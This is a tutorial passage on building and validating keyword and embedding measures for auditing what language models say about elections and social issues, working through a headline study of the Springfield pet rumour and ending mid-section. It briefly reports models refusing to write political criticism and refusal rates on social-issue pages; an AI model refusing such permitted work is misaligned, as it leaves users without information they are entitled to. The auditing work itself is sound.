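# Keyword and embedding measures for auditing what language models say on political and social matters: how to build, check and interpret them

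## What keyword and embedding audits do

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An audit is a systematic test of a model's outputs to judge a risk they pose. The auditor normally has no access to the training data or the code. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe auditing as repeatedly sending a system controlled inputs and analysing what comes back. On political and social matters, the risk may be that a chatbot gives a voter last year's deadline, repeats a false rumour without correcting it, or tells a story in a way that makes one side look guilty.

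Many people read these outputs. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans had used AI to get news at least occasionally. In another poll, from February 2026, 39 percent of US voters thought it very or somewhat likely that they would use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections.

A keyword audit automatically counts words from a fixed list in every output, while an embedding audit converts every output into a list of numbers (an embedding) and compares those lists. The auditor then treats the count or distance as a measure of something that nobody can count directly, such as slant, though it is hard to establish that the count or distance does measure it.

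### Who audits political outputs

Non-profits did much of the visible work before the November 2026 US midterms. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue put voters' questions to six models in English and Spanish for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. States United's *AI and Elections* covers ChatGPT and Google AI. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news.

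Academics tend to run larger or more unusual audits. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) followed 12 models through the last months of the campaign. In *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026) steered nine models towards a political ideology and then tested them.

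Governments also audit language models, mostly those from other countries. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely a model's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The think tank CEPA reported that Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on Estonian security. Outside government, Meta's Oversight Board compared how often 10 commercial models refuse to write political criticism. The refusal rate averaged 34 percent for countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent for freer ones, according to Osmonbekov (2026), a Fortune article on state censorship and AI models.

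Developers also evaluate their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts across 100 topics, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach a topic from opposing sides.

Government officials now read these self-assessments. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget office, ordered federal agencies to write truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into new contracts for language models. Agencies may also ask vendors for their bias test results and methods. The policy allows vendors to evaluate themselves, which Hickok (2026) objects to, and it leaves procurement staff to decide how much to rely on a neutrality score.

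### Why auditors automate

The team at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected 2,400 answers. Seven analysts hand-coded the 1,800 answers to ordinary voter questions after a language model had checked them for possible errors. A language model coded the other 600, which were answers to leading questions. This took a lot of work even though the team ran each prompt only once.

Comparing models precisely requires asking each question more than once, because a model can answer the same question differently a minute later. Metaxa and Engler report from preliminary work that a reliable result takes fifteen to twenty-five repeats of each prompt. Twenty repeats would have turned 2,400 answers into 48,000. At two minutes per answer, one person would need 1,600 hours, or forty full-time weeks, to get through them, and the answers would still cover only one month.

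Audits that follow models over time produce far more text to read. Cen and colleagues asked more than 12,000 questions on a near-daily schedule for almost four months, sending 2.49 million requests to OpenAI's models alone. Fortune (2025) put the total at 16 million responses. Reading them at one minute each would take one person roughly 150 working years. Korver and colleagues treat automation as necessary for processing enough data, and Anthropic calls the manual version of its own test "prohibitively labor-intensive" at the scale it wanted.

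Reading a random sample of answers works well for estimating one overall rate, and often an auditor should do only that. It doesn't work for finding out which model changed, on which topic, in which week, because a sample of 1,000 answers spread over 400 topics leaves two or three per topic.

### From construct to claim

An automatic audit starts from a construct, the thing the auditor wants to measure but cannot observe directly. The auditor instead uses a proxy, a quantity that a computer can observe. The auditor applies the proxy to the model's outputs to get a score, then uses the score to support a claim about the model or the company behind it. For example, *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) tests language models on producing political news and uses the rate of undesirable outputs as a proxy for the likelihood of harm.

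Any step in that chain can fail. Refusals are a simple example. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia pages on social issues and tracked how often they declined. The construct is content moderation, a company's policy of keeping its model away from certain material. The proxy is wording, so a response counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but" or "I can't repeat".

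In the first run on GPT-4.1, 103 of 166 refusals gave the text's length as the reason, which seems unrelated to its subject. The researchers doubt that reason, since the models repeated many longer texts. The phrase list also misses cases in which a model neither repeats the page nor apologizes, and the published rate leaves them out. The proxy therefore includes some cases outside the construct and misses some inside it.

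The score is the percentage of pages refused under each topic. Each topic has about ten pages, so one extra refusal raises the score by about ten percentage points. From 15 August 2025, the team shortened pages that were refused for length and tried again. This was sensible, but it can lower the score even if the model hasn't changed.

GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel-related pages rose in August 2025, during the war in Gaza. OpenAI may have changed its policy, but Metaxa (who worked on the refusal study) and Engler write that data of this kind cannot prove a causal link. Readers can see all of these weaknesses only because Dai and colleagues published their phrases and procedures.

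Some problems come from how an audit defines what it measures. OpenAI divides political bias into five parts: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic scores whether paired answers show equal effort, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses, and it concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other even if both companies calculated their scores correctly.

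Even on accuracy, audits report different results. Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections, while de la Fuente and colleagues coded 6 percent of English answers to ordinary voter questions as inaccurate and another 6 percent as outdated. Different questions and models surely explain part of that gap, but nobody can tell from the percentages how much comes from different rules for what counts as an error.

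### How a word-list measure works

A word-list measure is a score or label computed by matching text against a fixed list of words, phrases or patterns. The program typically converts the text to lower case, splits it into words and counts the matches. The auditor may flag a text on a single match, as with the refusals, or may need to divide the count by the length of the text so that long answers do not score high merely for being long.

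Hase's *Tutorial 14*, a teaching text on automated text analysis, gives a typical example. It applies a general-purpose dictionary of positive and negative words to 2,833 British news articles about immigration. An article counts as negative if it has a larger share of negative words than positive ones. A 200-word article with nine negative matches and six positive ones has shares of 4.5 and 3 percent, so it counts as negative. The rule labels 1,431 of the articles negative in moments.

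Keyword matching ignores how a word is used in a sentence. The headline "Police find no sign of a crime wave" still counts as a match for "crime". *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) criticizes static word lists in general for failing to capture shifts in context.

### How an embedding works

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network produces it after being trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar lists. Cen and colleagues used a small, fast network that turns each response into 384 numbers. No single number stands for a trait such as "hostile to immigrants", so an embedding is informative only when compared with other embeddings.

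The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the three-number embeddings u = (2, 1, 0) and v = (1, 2, 0), the top is 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4. Each length is √5, so the bottom is 5 and the similarity is 0.8. Doubling every number in u leaves the similarity at 0.8, because it depends only on the directions of the two embeddings. The similarity between u and w = (0, 0, 3) is 0, which means that they are at right angles. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1. Many studies, including Cen and colleagues', instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

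An auditor can use embedding similarity to compare a model's answer today with its answer last week and look for sudden changes, or to check which of two reference texts an answer is closer to. But a similarity of 0.8 doesn't show whether the texts share a topic, a tone, a format or a stock opening sentence. For example, "The rumour is true" and "The rumour is false" differ only in the word that matters to an auditor of misinformation.

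### What speaks for these measures

Keyword and embedding measures cost almost nothing to run once the outputs have been collected. Cen and colleagues spent about $33,000, on top of $11,300 in donated credits, and every charge on their itemised bill was for querying models and search engines. An ordinary laptop can count the words in all the outputs.

They are also repeatable. The same keyword list applied to the same text gives the same count, no matter who runs it or when. An embedding is equally stable as long as the auditor keeps the same version of the network that produces it. Human readers are less consistent because their judgments drift, they get tired, and some leave the team.

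Another advantage of a word list is that critics can inspect it. The phrases Dai and colleagues used for GPT-4.1 fit in a single table cell, and anyone who thinks one of them is wrong can delete it and rerun the count. Embeddings are much harder to inspect, because a critic can rerun the calculation but can't identify which number caused an error.

### Checking a measure against human labels

Suppose trained readers label a sample of the texts. Each text then has two labels, the measure's and the human's, and a two-by-two table holds every combination. Hase drew 30 of the immigration articles at random and had one person code them:

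| | Human label: negative | Human label: not negative |
|---|---|---|
| Word list: negative | 8 | 6 |
| Word list: not negative | 2 | 14 |

Five common scores come out of those four numbers.

| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged items that are correct | 8 / (8 + 6) | 0.57 |
| Recall | share of true items that the measure flags | 8 / (8 + 2) | 0.80 |
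| Specificity | share of items without the feature that the measure leaves unflagged | 14 / (14 + 6) | 0.70 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.57 × 0.80 / (0.57 + 0.80) | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | share of all items on which the two labels match | (8 + 14) / 30 | 0.73 |

The word list flags most of the negative articles, but it also flags too many that aren't negative. It marks 14 of the 30 articles as negative, while the human coder found 10. Hase suggests that the list may include too many words that are poor signs of negativity.

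Accuracy is often quoted but easy to misread. A rule that never flags anything would match the human label on 20 of these 30 articles, an accuracy of 0.67, while finding none of the 10 negative articles. This rule's accuracy rises as the feature gets rarer.

Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the share of outputs that are negative. If the same word list, with the same recall and specificity, is applied to 1,000 outputs of which only 50 are negative, it catches 40 of the 50. It also flags 30 percent of the other 950, which is 285 false alarms, so precision falls from 0.57 to 0.12. Auditors often look for rare failures, so this example is closer to the normal case than the balanced sample is.

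### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the degree that it captures the construct it is said to measure. A word list is perfectly reliable on a fixed text, but that is not evidence of validity, because the list will produce the same false alarms every time.

Reports often confuse reliability with validity. Anthropic used a language model to grade its paired answers and, for what it calls a validity check, had other models grade a subsample. Its main grader agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent between human graders in a similar exercise. The grading is therefore consistent, but two graders can agree because they share a mistake.

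Social scientists faced this problem long before chatbots. They have long counted words in content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, speeches and other texts, and comparison with human coding was already standard when researchers began automating the work. Hase quotes "Validate, Validate, Validate," the advice the political scientists Grimmer and Stewart gave in 2013.

She also reports a doubt about treating human coding as the gold standard, as researchers often do. Coders differ in how they read the same text, and for some constructs it is debatable whether a true value exists. Only one person read the 30 articles in the table, and a second reader might well have called some of those six false alarms negative.

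## Defining framing, correction and identity reference

To measure a risk such as "language models stir up prejudice against migrants", researchers must first decide which outputs would qualify. The headline study is a good example because its team published most of the steps in making that decision.

### The headline study

Raman and colleagues built their audit around Donald Trump's false claim, made in the September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The moderators fact-checked him during the debate, but the claim still spread.

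The team took one article from each of 14 news outlets, all from the three days starting with the debate. Six outlets were national, four were international, three were local to Ohio, and one was The Haitian Times, which serves the Haitian diaspora. Five models then wrote headlines for every article: Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and LLaMA 4 Maverick. The team dropped a sixth, Grok, because its headlines were rarely coherent. Newer models have replaced all five, so the method matters more now than the scores.

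Journalists phrase requests differently, so the team varied the prompt in three ways. The prompt either asked for Associated Press style or specified no style. It requested a headline "for" the article or one "that summarizes" it. The headline was described as "clear, unbiased", as "factual, informative", or not at all. These options give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 wordings, and 168 combinations of article and wording for each model.

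The team must have run some combinations more than once, since a few of its reported rates are smaller than 1 in 168, but it doesn't give the total, so readers can't work out margins of error. Extra headlines would also add less precision than their number suggests, because they all come from the same 14 articles about the same rumour.

### From two rights to a set of counts

The study starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out how companies should assess the harm they might do. An assessor looks at scale (how severe the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (whether anyone can put it right). The study adds likelihood, as many practitioners do. It leaves remediability out of the counts because that depends on editors and readers and can't be judged from a headline alone.

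Access to information and freedom of thought seemed to be the rights most at stake. The table shows what the team counted for each, and the last column lists the assumptions needed to use that count as a proxy for the risk.

| Right | Risk factor | What the team counted | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Scale | Whether a headline corrects the claim explicitly, implicitly or not at all | Less direct correction does more harm |
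| Access to information | Likelihood | Share of headlines of each type | Newsrooms use similar prompts on similar stories |
| Access to information | Scope | Share of uncorrected headlines that name the group | Naming the group spreads the harm to its members |
| Freedom of thought | Scale and likelihood | Share of headlines that strengthen or reverse the partisan lean of the original headline | The original headline is a fair baseline |
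| Freedom of thought | Scope | Change in how often headlines name the group, compared with the originals | More or less naming changes whom readers blame |

Scope is the weakest part here. It is meant to measure how many people a harm affects, but a headline's wording doesn't show that, because the same headline could reach ten readers or ten million.

The final ratings are also loosely defined. Raman and colleagues rated the likelihood of harm to access to information as "medium" after finding that 18.5 percent of headlines left the claim uncorrected. They set no threshold, so another auditor could rate the likelihood "high" based on the same percentage.

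### What the human readers answered

Before automating anything, two authors read 120 of the generated headlines and all 14 originals. They answered 16 yes/no questions about each headline and placed it on a five-point scale from right to left.

Many of the questions concern wording, such as whether the headline mentions the group's ethnic identity or immigration status, or whether it describes Trump's statement as a "claim", as false or as racist. A word list has a decent chance of reproducing the answers to these. Other questions require judgment, such as whether the headline is "clear and unbiased" or whether it "perpetuates" Trump's claim. A word list can't be used to determine what counts as perpetuating a claim if the readers haven't agreed on that themselves.

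The generated headlines used a narrow vocabulary, so the team concluded that words were closely tied to the features it wanted to measure, and wrote keyword rules to approximate the readers' answers. Keyword rules are a reasonable choice for short headlines about one rumour, but a much worse one for long chatbot answers on a hundred topics. The team published its questions, but not the full keyword lists or the rule that turns answers into a correction type, so outsiders have to judge the categories by the examples.

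### Correction

The study sorts headlines into three types. An explicit correction clearly states that the claim is false. An implicit correction discredits the claim without directly stating that it is false. A headline with no correction mentions or implies the claim and leaves it standing. The results, in percent of each model's headlines, were:

| Model | Explicit | Implicit | None |
|---|---|---|---|
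| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8 | 20.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 17.7 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 48.2 | 27.0 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3 | 30.5 | 23.3 |

The definitions are less clear when applied to the team's own examples. "Trump Repeats Debunked Claims About Haitian Immigrants During Debate" counts as an implicit correction. But debunking a claim means showing that it's false, so "debunked claims" tells a reader at least as much as "false claims". A model that uses "debunked" instead of "false" is credited with fewer explicit corrections, though few readers would notice the difference.

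The ranking depends on whether implicit corrections are counted. Claude leads GPT-4o by more than nine percentage points on explicit corrections alone. When implicit corrections are included, GPT-4o is slightly ahead, at about 87 percent to Claude's 86.

"Ohio Leaders Deny Claims of Haitian Migrants Eating Pets" is also labeled implicit, and the label fits better here. Readers learn that officials dispute the claim, but those who distrust officials may still believe it. The implicit category therefore includes some corrections as strong as any explicit one and some that are quite weak.

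The oddest example listed under "no correction" is the headline "Findlay Mayor Says City Managing Growing Haitian Population Amid Springfield Controversy". It doesn't mention pets, so it fits the definition only if "Springfield Controversy" implies the claim about them, which is a stretch. Perhaps the keyword rules assigned this category to every headline without a correcting word, though the team doesn't say so.

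Two of the 14 original headlines, from the Toledo Blade and the Columbus Dispatch, don't mention the claim. If each article produced the same number of headlines, those two articles account for 14 percent of the total, which is more than Claude's entire uncorrected rate. The models did bring the claim into some of the headlines they wrote for these articles, so the real effect is smaller, but a fourth category for headlines that never mention the claim would have removed the doubt.

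A fourth category would also have fitted the study's account of the right better. Raman and colleagues list three ways to damage access to information: repeating the claim without signalling that it is false, omitting or playing down an important incident, and denying the claim without evidence or context. The three correction types cover only the first. A headline that omits the claim is counted with the uncorrected ones, while a bare "Trump falsely claims" earns the top grade without any evidence. Headlines have little room for evidence, so not requiring it is defensible, but the measure then covers less than the right it is supposed to represent.

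### Identity reference

The proxy for identity reference is whether a headline contains a term such as "Haitian", "immigrant" or "migrant". The assumption is that naming a group next to an uncorrected falsehood ties the group more firmly to the accusation.

The headline "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets" supports this. The Haitian Times, however, ran "Trump repeats racist claims about Haitians in Ohio while debating Harris". It named Haitians so that readers would know who was under attack, and deleting the word would hide that. Replacing "Haitians" with "immigrants" isn't neutral either, because it extends the accusation from one community to all immigrants.

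Raman and colleagues recognise that removing the name can obscure the racial targeting and that overusing it can reinforce the association. Since both a rise and a fall in the count can do harm, an auditor can't tell whether a change is good or bad without reading the headlines to see how they use the name. A headline may use it to attach the group to the accusation, to identify the people the accusation hurts, or to introduce members of the group as people with something to say, as in the Dispatch's "Springfield Haitians, other residents respond".

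The choice of words matters too. These are the percentages of each model's uncorrected headlines that contained each kind of term:

| Model | Ethnicity | "Immigrant" | "Migrant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 72.8 | 62.4 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.8 | 44.1 | 41.3 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 69.1 | 38.6 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.9 | 65.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 51.0 | 41.4 |

The study's text describes GPT-4o as having the lowest overall rate of identity references, but the figure it cites for "migrant", 41.4 percent, is the highest of the five models. The human readers answered a single question about immigration status, which the results split into two near-synonyms. If few headlines used both words, GPT-4o mentioned immigration status in about 92 percent of its uncorrected headlines and LLaMA in about 75 percent. GPT-4o could well be the least restrained model, depending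 on whether the two words are counted together.

### The denominator problem

Claude named ethnicity in 72.8 percent of its uncorrected headlines, the highest figure of the five. Raman and colleagues conclude that when Claude fails to correct the claim, it often does so while emphasising the targeted group. But Claude rarely failed. To find how often a model does both things, multiply the share of headlines it leaves uncorrected by the share of those that name ethnicity:

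| Model | Uncorrected | Of those, name ethnicity | Both, as a share of all headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24.8% | 69.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.3% | 62.9% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.7% | 71.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 51.9% | 6.6% |

In 1,000 headlines, Claude would produce about 100 that name Haitians and leave the claim uncorrected, and LLaMA would produce about 171. By this measure, Claude ranks second best of the five models instead of worst, even though the headlines are the same.

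The right figure depends on who is using it. A newsroom that publishes whatever the model writes should use the share of all headlines, because its readers will see all of them. An editor who already catches every uncorrected headline and wants to know what those headlines contain should use the share among them.

Neither figure shows whether Claude emphasises ethnicity more when it fails. That requires comparing its uncorrected headlines with the rest, which the study doesn't report, but its other results allow a rough comparison. Two of the 14 original headlines (14.3 percent) name Haitians, and Claude's rate across all its headlines was 68.4 percentage points higher. If each article produced the same number of headlines, Claude named ethnicity in about 83 percent of all its headlines, more than the 72.8 percent among the uncorrected ones.

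The other four models also named Haitians in most headlines, but less often in those that failed to correct the claim. Their rates were between 73 and 83 percent overall and between 52 and 72 percent among uncorrected headlines. This weakens the study's case for rating the scope of harm to access to information as high, which it bases on "disproportionate group representation" in the uncorrected headlines.

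### Framing

Raman and colleagues take their definition of framing from the media scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, which presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, communist rebels as their cause, atheistic aggression as the moral issue and US support for the other side as the solution.

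Set beside the 16 annotation questions, this definition shows some gaps:

| What a frame can do | In a Springfield headline | Questions in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | A politician's falsehood, or a town's growing migrant population | On the accusation and on population growth |
| Identify a cause | Trump, the people who started the rumour, or the migrants | None |
| Judge morally | "Racist claims" | On "racist" and "extremist" |
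| Suggest a remedy | A town working to welcome immigrants | None |

A frame does not have to do all four, and headlines are short, so the gaps may not have mattered much here, but they would in an audit of full articles.

The study then measures framing by placing each headline on a left–right axis and by calculating distances between embeddings. A single number cannot show which part of the frame has changed. The Dispatch's original headline described Springfield's Haitians and other residents responding to being at the centre of an immigration debate. One model changed this to "Trump's Unsubstantiated Claims About Haitian Immigrants Spark Controversy in Springfield". The study presents this as an example of an ideological flip, but it is debatable whether the headline has moved from one side of politics to the other. By Entman's definition, the problem and its cause have changed, because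 the story is now about Trump instead of the residents.

Entman offers some support for word counts, writing that frames show up in the presence or absence of certain keywords and stock phrases. But he criticizes coders who add up positive and negative messages as if all were equally prominent. Position, repetition and familiarity with a symbol all affect what readers notice.

Omissions are even harder to detect. According to Entman, American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. It left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A program counting "war" and "sanctions" would have shown a lively debate, and would have revealed the missing option only if someone had put "negotiation" on the keyword list.

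Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, distinguish two kinds of framing that an audit can easily confuse. Equivalency framing presents the same facts in different words, while emphasis framing selects different facts. Entman recounts the best-known experiment on equivalency, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 of them, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent chose the same programme when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

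Headlines differ mostly in emphasis, which takes careful reading to identify. Kunjar and colleagues used Entman's four elements of framing to study 3,314 American news articles from the 2022 mpox epidemic. Human coders consistently did better than generative language models.

Even a perfect measure of framing would describe only the text. Entman points out that a frame in a text may not influence readers, because they bring their own ideas to it. Freedom of thought is a right of the readers, so the study's claims about it need evidence about people, which headlines cannot provide.

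### Measurement theory

Social scientists have a theory for problems like these, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. Their central point is that using a proxy means making an assumption, which an auditor should state and test. Using income to measure social status assumes that the two rise and fall together, which fails for a wealthy artist with a small salary. Using arrests to measure crime assumes that the police arrest everyone who commits a crime and no one else.

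Their most instructive case is several American healthcare models that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. In one model, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. The errors from a bad proxy can fall mostly on one group, and in an audit that group may be the models that favour a particular word.

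Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the path from construct to score into four levels. Applied to correction, they look like this:

| Level | In the headline study |
|---|---|
| Background concept: the broad idea, with all its meanings | Misinformation that goes uncorrected |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition | A headline that mentions or implies the pet claim without correcting it |
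| Measurement instruments: the tools and procedures | Annotation questions and keyword rules |
| Measurements: the results | 13.8 percent for Claude |

Separating the levels keeps arguments about the definition apart from arguments about the program. A Haitian resident of Springfield can argue, without reading any code, about whether "debunked" counts as an explicit correction, while checking that the program found every "debunked" is a technical matter. When auditors go straight from the broad idea to the tool, they settle both questions in the software. Wallach and colleagues found this problem in two popular tests for stereotypes, where crowdworkers had to rely on their own notions of what a stereotype is. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further and calls many AI benchmarks "largely useless" because they lack evidence that they measure what they should.

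Checking against labelled examples is only one narrow test of validity, according to Wallach and colleagues. Both papers list seven kinds of evidence, here turned into questions about the correction measure:

| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look reasonable to someone who reads a few headlines? |
| Content | Does the measure cover every way of correcting the claim, and nothing else? |
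| Convergent | Does it agree with another measure of correction that has already held up? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things, such as hostility to Trump? |
| Predictive | Does it predict something outside the headline, such as whether readers believe the claim? |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm things already known about corrections? |
| Consequential | What happens once people act on the scores? |

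The Findlay headline is a problem for both face and content validity. The consequences of using a measure also deserve thought early, because a company could raise its explicit score by training its model to put "false" in every headline about a politician. Measures can share a mistake, just as graders can. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two crime-risk scores will agree if both rely on arrests.

A better classifier won't make up for a loose definition. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) distinguish errors in the definition from errors in applying it, and compare four real codebooks that define "protest" differently. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, while another has no size requirement and includes such violence. A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows describes a protest under some of the codebooks but not others,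 and each answer is correct under its own codebook's rules.

Suppose an audit labels 200 of 1,000 headlines "no correction", and 80 of those never mention the claim. The reported rate is 20 percent, but if the auditor wanted to know how often models repeat the claim uncorrected, the answer is 12 percent. A flawless classifier using the same definition would still produce the 20 percent figure. Statistical corrections based on human labels don't fix this error either, because the humans follow the same definition. Halterman and Keith confirmed this in simulations, where more accurate labels made the estimates more precise but left them just as biased.

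### Writing the codebook

A codebook contains the definitions and the rules for applying them. Halterman and Keith describe three levels of detail: the label alone ("Is this a correction?"), the label with a dictionary definition, and a definition written for the project, with explicit rules on what to include and exclude. Political audits nearly always need the project-specific kind. Questions from human coders used to make analysts clarify their definitions, but a language model will produce plausible labels from the label name alone.

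1. Write down the question, the unit and the denominator. For example: of all headlines a model writes about these articles, how many repeat the pet claim without giving readers any sign that it is false? That wording already settles whether to divide by all headlines or only by the failures.

2. Collect the competing meanings of the concept from earlier research and from the people the audit concerns. Wallach and colleagues give the example of an audit of demeaning text that overlooked calling disabled people "inspirational", which people with disabilities could have pointed out.

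3. Break the concept into parts that a reader can see. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, do this with sentence patterns that have slots to fill. A pattern for correction could be "mentions the claim and gives [verdict] on the authority of [source]". The verdict could be false, unsupported, disputed or none, and the source could be the headline itself, an official or a fact-checker. "Debunked claims" and "leaders deny claims" then get different entries, and the auditor can decide later how to group them.

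4. Turn the parts into yes/no questions. *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023) reports that questions of this kind, which the communication researchers Semetko and Valkenburg devised for news frames, improved the quality of annotation. "Does the headline mention the pet claim?" should come first, because a no makes the questions about correction irrelevant.

5. Give each question a rule for inclusion, a rule for exclusion, and examples on both sides of the line. The most useful examples are the ones that caused arguments. A rule that is too loose leaves coders guessing, and one that is too tight shuts out real cases.

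6. State how the answers combine. A headline that mentions the claim and has the verdict "none" is uncorrected, and a headline that never mentions the claim goes into its own category. The rule should also cover headlines that fit two types, such as one in which Trump "falsely" claims something and officials deny it.

7. Try the codebook on a small batch, preferably with two people working separately, and revise it where they disagree. Then fix the wording and date it before building any word list, so that nobody can adjust the definition to suit what the software finds easy.

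A language model can help draft definitions, though the results are mixed. Agarwal and colleagues had one expert judge three specifications of hate-based rhetoric, two written by AI and one based on published research. All three scored 1 out of 5 for clarity, so people evidently find this hard too. A well-drafted definition can still be wrong for the audit. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) notes that AI can draft rubrics but "cannot tell the researcher which operationalization answers the research question".

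## Building word-list measures and finding where they misread text

After fixing the codebook, researchers turn it into words and rules that a program can match. Most misreadings can be traced to a particular step in this process, so it helps to take the steps in order.

### Choosing seed words

A word list starts with seed words, the terms that the auditor already knows to be relevant. According to *LGDE* (2024), these usually come from experts, earlier research or existing lists. *LGDE* treats expanding the list as a search for more words in the texts under study that make the list represent the topic better, as measured by a score such as F1.

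People leave out many relevant words when they write lists from memory. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) gives two likely reasons. First, language has many ways to refer to the same thing, some of them indirect, and even more when the thing is abstract, such as homophobia or a government policy. Second, recalling some words can block others. Someone who has just written down "false", "falsely" and "untrue" may feel finished without thinking of "hoax" or "made up".

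A language model can generate many candidate words for a list. To build word lists for demographic groups, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, asked GPT-4.1 for 300 words at a time and repeated each request 15 times. This produced 1,154 female terms and 1,358 male terms.

Most of those were removed. The team kept a word only if it was a correct label for the group, referred to no other group, carried no stereotype, and was not a personal name or a compound such as "male developer". A single reviewer checked 324 frequent pairs and kept 142. The reviewer rejected "manager" because it is ambiguous, and removed "conservative" from the list for Judaism because it is only an association. Another reviewer might reasonably have kept a different list.

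Relying on one person is even riskier with political vocabulary. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022) examines two notions of honesty in tweets by US politicians. The researchers built a word list for each notion, starting one of them from words such as "believe", "opinion" and "feel". They expanded both lists automatically and removed duplicates and words that appeared on both. Survey participants then rated every word, and the researchers moved a word to the other list if its ratings fit that list better.

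### Adding variants from real outputs

The next step is to run the list on a pilot batch, read what it missed, and add the missing terms. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of teenagers' online posts about AI, did this, adding "AI" as a standalone word and product names such as Copilot and PolyBuzz, but leaving out ambiguous generic terms. On 297 hand-coded posts, the revised list had a precision of 91.5 percent and a recall of 85.5 percent. Such scores overstate a list's accuracy if they come from the same posts that were used to revise it.

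The study also reports precision for each keyword. More audits should do this, because an overall score doesn't show which keyword to fix. "AI" matched 78 posts, 9 of them wrongly, while "ChatGPT" matched 48, all correctly. "AI-generated" matched only 4 posts, 3 of them correctly, which is too few to judge its precision.

An audit that compares models should draw its variants equally from all of them. Otherwise the list will fit one model's wording better than another's, and its error rates will differ by model.

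### Stems and phrases

A stem matches every word that begins with it, so "fals" covers "false", "falsely" and "falsehoods" in one entry. Short stems risk matching unrelated words. For example, "den" matches "denies" and "denied", but also "Denver".

The program also has to match terms only at the start of a word, because a search for the letters "migrant" will match every "immigrant". Raman and colleagues must have avoided this in their headline audit, because they found "migrant" in far fewer of Claude's uncorrected headlines than "immigrant". A search that confused the two would have found "migrant" in at least as many headlines as "immigrant".

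Some meanings exist only in phrases. The phrase "no evidence" suggests that a headline corrects a claim, but a program that matches only the word "evidence" would miss this. It should therefore look for phrases before single words.

### Negation rules

The usual negation rule checks the few words before a match for "not", "no" or "never". If it finds one, it cancels the match or counts it for the opposite category. A three-word window is a common-sense choice for headlines. A longer window catches negations farther from the match but also picks up some that apply to another part of the sentence.

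The phrases "not true" and "no evidence" signal a correction, but they also contain negations. If the program applies the negation rule inside these phrases, it will discard some of the best evidence of corrections.

### Counting and dividing by length

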